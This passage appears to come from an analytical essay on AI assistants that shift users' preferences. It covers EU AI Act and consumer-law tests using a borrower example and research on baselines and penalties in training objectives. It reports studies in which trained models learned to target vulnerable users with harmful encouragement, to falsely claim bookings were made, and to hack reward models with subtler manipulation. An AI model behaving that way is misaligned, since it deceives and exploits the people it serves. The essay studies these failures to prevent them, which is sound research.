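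For the AI Act, the Commission starts from the "average" individual within the group that a system affects. But the article also mentions the behaviour of "a person", so the Commission lets authorities consider specific individuals when the average is hard to apply, for instance when the manipulation is personalised. This exception could matter a good deal for assistants. Suppose Petra's earlier chats with the lender's assistant show that she is terrified of missing bargains, and the assistant invents the deadline only for her. Typical applicants would never see it, so there is little point in asking how they would respond. The authority then has to judge what Petra would have done, and no experiment can show that directly.

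### Compass Banca

The Court of Justice considered how careful the average consumer is in a case that also began with loans. Compass Banca, an Italian bank, gave customers an insurance contract to sign together with their loan contract. The insurance was optional and covered risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority found that many customers believed the two came as a single package. It called this "framing" and asked the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank thought this was disproportionate and offered other commitments, but the authority considered them insufficient and in 2019 fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive commercial practice.

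The seven days would have given the authority roughly the comparison it lacked. A customer who already has her loan can hardly think it depends on buying insurance. If she still buys the insurance a week later, the false impression probably made no difference to her decision, and if she doesn't, it may have.

The bank appealed, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the law should still treat the average consumer as the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, given what psychologists know about bias. In November 2024, the Court held that the existing definition of the average consumer allows for the possibility that constraints such as cognitive biases impair her ability to decide. But a practice that creates a risk of bias is unfair only if it is "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably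 observant and circumspect person.

The Court also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always aggressive or unfair. Framing doesn't in itself involve pressure, even if it is likely to create a bias. It can still mislead customers if it gives them the impression that they can't have the loan without the insurance, and the Court left it to the Italian courts to decide whether it did. *Who is the average consumer?* points out that, besides biases, the Court drew attention to the fact that loan applicants are normally in need, the contracts were complex, the two offers came together, and customers had little time. Petra also had little time, but she didn't need a kitchen the way some borrowers need money for rent.

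Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, thinks the judgment allows courts to change how they construct the average consumer. Hinrichs and De Hert call it a very cautious adaptation, because the threshold for proving distortion seems high. They compare it with an earlier ruling that even false information doesn't make a practice unlawful unless it is likely to change the consumer's decision. They expect courts in different countries to disagree about what counts as duly established. A planned Digital Fairness Act might bring clearer rules, though the EU was moving towards less digital regulation when they wrote in December 2025.

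The judgment concerns the directive, not the AI Act, but the Commission cites it in its guidelines. A lender that knows people hurry when they see a countdown therefore can't defend its assistant by arguing that countdowns don't affect the average person. An authority would still have to show that this countdown, in this setting, was likely to change a reasonably careful person's decision.

### When no single decision stands out

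Both laws are easier to apply to a signature than to a slow change in someone's habits. Suppose instead that Petra has had an assistant in her banking app for eight months. It compliments her whenever she treats herself, calls debts "plans", and never mentions a loan's total cost. One evening she asks it for €15,000, and it simply gives her the form.

If we remove only that evening's conversation, she would have found the form herself, so the assistant did not cause a decision she would not otherwise have taken. If we remove all eight months of flattery, she might never have wanted to borrow. The article refers to "a decision", and her only obvious decision comes after the influence has had most of its effect.

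The Commission loosens the wording to cover behaviour that people would not otherwise have engaged in, as well as decisions, and to include effects on how they form opinions and beliefs. The harm can take any length of time to appear, as long as it is reasonably likely, and the Commission mentions addiction-like behaviour in this connection. Psychological harm may build up over time, and the cumulative effects of many actions count towards its severity. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could eventually lead some to suicidal behaviour.

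Most of this concerns how to assess harm. The guidelines don't specify how far back the comparison should go. If Petra's conversations are judged separately, the requirement that a distortion be more than minor could exclude each one, as with the husband who took over his wife's decisions one at a time. It is probably better to read the article as treating the eight months as one influence. The article bans supplying and using a system, not sending a message, so it makes sense to compare Petra with how she would have been if the system had never used the technique.

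That comparison is much harder to prove. Over the eight months, Petra may also have had a pay rise, seen two friends get new kitchens and had her oven break, and the lender will say that these made her borrow. A randomized trial could help. If the lender gave some customers a version of the assistant that stated the full cost of every loan and didn't praise spending, an authority could compare how much the two groups borrowed during the trial. This would show the assistant's average effect on customers, but it would work less well the more the assistant adapted to each customer.

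The ban could still apply even if Petra has read the interest rate, the monthly payment and the terms for late payment before signing. The Commission's idea of an informed decision includes understanding the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. Petra knows what the loan costs but not why she has come to want it, so her decision may not be informed under this definition.

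## Building a baseline into an AI system's objective

A regulator has to wait until the assistant has influenced Petra before comparing her decision with the one she would otherwise have made. A developer could make a similar comparison during training and lower the assistant's score whenever it moves a user's preferences away from a baseline. But the developer would have to choose the baseline in advance and express it as a formula, and training may then produce a system that exploits whatever the formula leaves out.

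### Why changing what users want can pay

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends on clicks or approval, a system can raise it by giving people more of what they want, or by getting them to want something that is easier to supply. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain how the second happens with recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos users see. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because there is more content for them, and strong tastes can produce more engagement than mild ones. A system that plans far enough ahead can therefore raise its score by first moving users towards such tastes.

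*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. It breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third. Making the system optimize only the next step's reward would remove the incentive to change Bob, but it can create other incentives. For example, such a system would choose a misleading headline that gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that optimizes over more steps might avoid it.

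Researchers have also used approval to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper, describes training on "Love" reactions from users of Meta's AI chatbot, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. About one message in 1,000 received one of these reactions.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on approval can do by training a small language model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those who would approve of encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to identify them from background information and treated the others appropriately. In another setting,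 a booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users falsely that it had booked their tickets, or to raise doubts about whether they should travel.

### Reward minus a penalty

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for shifting preferences:

score = reward − *w* × (distance between the user's preferences and the baseline)

The weight *w* determines how much reward the system must gain to make a shift worthwhile.

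Suppose Petra's wish to borrow for a new kitchen is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any assistant, it would rise to 0.7 over the next eight months because her friends are getting new kitchens. The lender's assistant could hold it at 0.5, let it rise to 0.7 or push it to 0.9. The assistant earns more reward the more she wants to borrow. The numbers are invented, and *w* is 10.

| Petra's final preference | Reward | Distance from her starting preference | Distance from where she would have been | Score, temporal baseline | Score, counterfactual baseline |
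|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 3 |
| Drifts to 0.7 | 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Pushed to 0.9 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | 5 |

Without a penalty, the assistant does best by pushing her to 0.9. With the temporal baseline, it does best by holding her at 0.5, which means working against her friends' influence and perhaps her own thinking. With the counterfactual baseline, it does best by letting her drift. If *w* were below 5, the assistant would do best by pushing her under either baseline, so a small penalty may not change its behavior.

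### Three baselines from work on side effects

Developers must also choose a baseline when they try to stop a robot from breaking things on the way to its goal. Researchers who study such side effects have compared three baselines, and Carroll and colleagues (2022) treat choosing a baseline for preferences as the same problem.

One baseline is the starting state, where the robot loses points for any difference between the world now and the world when it began. This baseline doesn't require a forecast, but it rewards the robot for preventing changes that have other causes. An assistant trained this way would gain by keeping its user from changing. It might discourage a teenager from outgrowing the music he liked at fifteen, or reassure Petra about borrowing when a friend's trouble with debt starts to put her off it.

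A baseline of inaction from the start compares the current state with how things would be by now if the system had never done anything. The assistant is then not penalized for Petra's drift to 0.7. The problem with this baseline is offsetting, in which a system undoes its own useful work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Since the vase would have broken without the robot, the robot can collect its reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, suppose Petra asks the assistant to help her give up the kitchen, and it earns its reward when she withdraws her application. She is now at 0.3 and the baseline is 0.7, so the assistant can reduce its penalty by talking her into borrowing again.

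But offsetting is sometimes desirable. If the assistant had accidentally made Petra fonder of debt, we would want it to reverse the effect. One way to discourage undesirable offsetting is to give the reward only while the task remains done, so that the robot loses the reward if it puts the vase back.

The remaining baseline is inaction at each step, which compares the latest action with doing nothing at that moment. Because each comparison starts afresh, the system gains nothing by undoing its earlier work, but it can escape the penalty for delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the robot does just before it lands. Similarly, an assistant might sign Petra up for a daily newsletter about luxury kitchens. Her preferences hardly change that day, and on every later day, doing nothing means the newsletter keeps coming, so the assistant can avoid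 a penalty for its gradual effect on her.

A developer could add a forecast and penalize the assistant for the newsletter's predicted effects when it signs her up. But cancelling the newsletter later wouldn't remove the penalty, so the assistant would have no reason to cancel. A self-driving car trained this way might be penalized for a predicted collision when it accelerates towards a red light, and then gain nothing by braking.

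The distance measure can also favour gradual influence. Suppose Petra would otherwise have stayed at 0.5, and the penalty at each step is the square of the shift. Moving her to 0.9 in one conversation gives a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16. Moving her there in twenty conversations, by 0.02 each time, gives a total of 20 × 0.02² = 0.008, a twentieth as much.

Both inaction baselines also require a definition of doing nothing. A robot can stand still, but if Petra asks whether she can afford the kitchen, silence or a refusal to discuss it might discourage her. Carroll and colleagues (2024) assume that a system always has some action that counts as doing nothing, but acknowledge that this action can be hard to identify in practice.

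### Penalizing shifts in a recommender system

Carroll and colleagues (2022) train a model of users on records of what past recommenders showed them and what they chose. Before releasing a new recommender, a company could use this model to predict how the recommender would change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues measure the predicted shifts against two baselines: the user's initial preferences and her "natural" preferences, which they define as those she would develop if the recommender showed her random items.

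They measure distance by engagement. For each item a user picks, they compare how much it engages her now with how much it would have engaged her if she had her baseline preferences. Write *r* for her present engagement, *r*₀ for engagement under her initial preferences and *r*ₙ for engagement under her natural ones. Subtracting a third of each gap gives

*r* − ⅓(*r* − *r*₀) − ⅓(*r* − *r*ₙ) = ⅓(*r* + *r*₀ + *r*ₙ).

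This matches their experiments, which gave the three terms equal weight. The recommender scores highest by showing items the user would like whichever of the three sets of preferences she had. A change in her taste does not lower its score if she would have liked the same items just as much without the change.

They tested the method on simulated users. The table compares two recommenders trained to maximize their scores over a whole series of recommendations.

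| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Engagement under initial preferences | Engagement under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender drove users towards a narrow range of tastes and showed them items they would not have liked under their initial or natural preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced current engagement by about 30%, which seems a lot for what Carroll and colleagues call a slight expense. The higher scores in the last two columns are partly to be expected, since the second recommender had learned to maximize those scores as part of its objective. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately designed the simulation so that manipulating preferences would be rewarded, and they say they can't guarantee that the results would carry over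 to real people.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) criticize both the initial-state baseline and the natural-shift baseline. People often change for the better without being manipulated, so distance from their initial state is a poor measure of harm. The natural-shift baseline allows for such changes but rests on an unstated value judgement. If users would become more polarized when left alone, a recommender that follows this baseline has to let them.

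The absence of a recommender is also ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that it could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. These could produce four different penalties for the same feed, just as the salad display's effect depended on what would have replaced it.

### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have evolved if the system had done nothing. They compare eight objectives for a system that can change what its user wants. The objectives differ mainly in which of the user's possible preferences they use to score the system's actions.

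| Objective | Preferences used to score each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at that moment | Rewards changing her so that later actions score higher |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves her satisfied |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Can lock in her old preferences or leave her unhappy with the result |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on improving her natural course and can still reward unwanted influence |
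| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at that moment, which must evolve as they would have without the system | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | Hers at that moment, ignoring the future | Limits what the system can do and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to make a value judgement |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | All those she could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

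Scoring actions by a person's initial preferences is different from penalizing distance from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward encourages him to become a poet, and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it. A large enough penalty on distance would have discouraged the assistant from starting. Maximizing initial reward can also lock in the preferences a person starts with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system scores higher by keeping him one, and by turning him back if he recovers.

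The last objective in the table is the most cautious, because it allows the system to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as inaction by all the preferences she could come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because with his original preferences he would never want to see conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. This protects him, but preferences that only manipulation could produce can also block an influence. If a teacher could cure a student of a prejudice, and the student could also become someone who cherished it, the objective might forbid the teacher from curing him.

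### Removing the incentive instead

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the reward for shifting preferences without penalizing the shift itself. A recommendation can earn clicks directly, because the user already likes the topic, or indirectly, by changing her tastes so that she clicks on more items later. A path-specific objective counts only the direct effect. It scores each action as if the user's preferences would follow their natural course whatever the system did.

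In one of their examples, an agent earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path, or 1 point for going the long way, because the ice cream melts before it arrives. A man is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if he were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing him and goes the long way. If he ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path.

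In Petra's table, the assistant's reward depends only on her final preference. If the calculation fixes that preference at 0.7, all three conversations earn 6 points. The assistant no longer gains by pushing her to 0.9, but it doesn't lose anything either.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the natural course: simulate what would happen under a default policy that the designers trust, use a rule for how preferences usually change, or assume that preferences stay as they are. The last is a temporal baseline, but it does less harm here because Petra's real preference no longer affects the assistant's score. Fixing her preference at 0.5 in the calculation therefore doesn't reward the assistant for keeping her real preference there.

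Path-specific training is safe only if the shifts that a system causes as a side effect are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues show this limitation in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The training slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but the drift continued because accurate recommendations kept showing people the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

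### Work on language-model assistants

Several papers test whether a language model can keep up with changes in what a user wants. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) scripts preference changes for simulated users, except for a control group of roughly 10%. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) uses generated histories in which a user's preferences appear, change and fade. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training a model on simulated users' replies and then abruptly reversing a user's preferences, for example from concise, casual answers to detailed, professional ones.

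In all three, the researchers decide how the preferences will change, so the assistant can't cause the changes or prevent them. An assistant that follows its users' changing tastes could do well on such tests even if it would also shift the tastes of real people.

*Model vs. User* (2026) tracks how strongly conversations with a model express certain values. Even when the assistant wasn't steered, its first reply expressed these values strongly and they weakened over later turns, which is consistent with influence from the user's messages. The better baseline for a steered conversation is therefore an unsteered one of the same length, rather than its own beginning. But a conversation can express values its user doesn't hold, so this drift isn't evidence that anyone came to want something different.

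Other researchers penalize the model's behaviour. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. During training, another language model periodically read samples of the output and wrote penalties for bad habits that the scoring system seemed to reward. A judge then applied the penalties to every response. Training could continue longer before quality declined, and the models did better on outside tests.

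This approach doesn't need a baseline for the user, but it relies on the judge to recognize bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that filtering out problematic conversations with a language model helped in some settings, but sometimes led the model being trained to learn subtler forms of manipulation.

None of these training methods lowers an assistant's score for changing what its user wants. Carroll, Farquhar and their colleagues did use such ideas in training experiments, but only for simulated recommenders, whose users choose from a limited range of items. Petra can tell an assistant anything, so a developer would have to infer her preferences from what she writes and then predict what they would have been without the assistant.

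### Change and autonomy

Even a perfect estimate of how far an assistant had moved Petra's preferences would not show whether it had reduced her autonomy. Suppose her preference for taking a €15,000 loan would have been 0.7 without the assistant. An honest assistant tells her that the loan would cost €8,800 in interest, and her preference drops to 0.3. A flattering assistant raises it to 0.9. A penalty proportional to the change would be twice as large for the honest assistant (0.4) as for the flattering one (0.2), even though the honest one gave her a reason to reconsider.

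An assistant can also interfere with someone's decision without changing their preferences. The model that Williams and colleagues trained falsely told users that it had booked their tickets, but the users wanted the tickets as much as before. The users of the chatbot therapist already wanted to do something harmful when it encouraged them. A preference-shift penalty could be zero in both cases.

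*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) is a framework for judging when influence is unethical. It separates reduced agency from harm and lists five ways an influence can reduce a person's agency: it can remove options, attach penalties or offers to them, act without consent, bypass reason, or be hard to resist. A distance between two sets of preferences doesn't measure any of these, so it would not distinguish an accurate warning from a subliminal one if both left Petra at 0.3.

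A developer who wanted to protect autonomy could try to put it into the formula directly:

score = reward − *w* × max(0, *A*(without the assistant) − *A*(with it))

This penalizes only losses of autonomy, whereas a distance would penalize a gain as much as an equal loss. But the formula needs a measure of *A*. On a reasons-based theory, the developer might test simulated users with something like the notice about yesterday's salad. That would help only if real users responded the same way. It would also reward the assistant for doing well on that particular test, perhaps by making users receptive to notices but no more thoughtful about anything else.

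Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest letting a person's preferences evaluate changes in those same preferences, which they think may help capture whether an influence is legitimate and respects autonomy. Petra could then approve if learning the kitchen's cost made her want it less, and object if flattery made her want it more. But if her approval affected the assistant's score, the assistant could raise its score by changing which influences she approved of.
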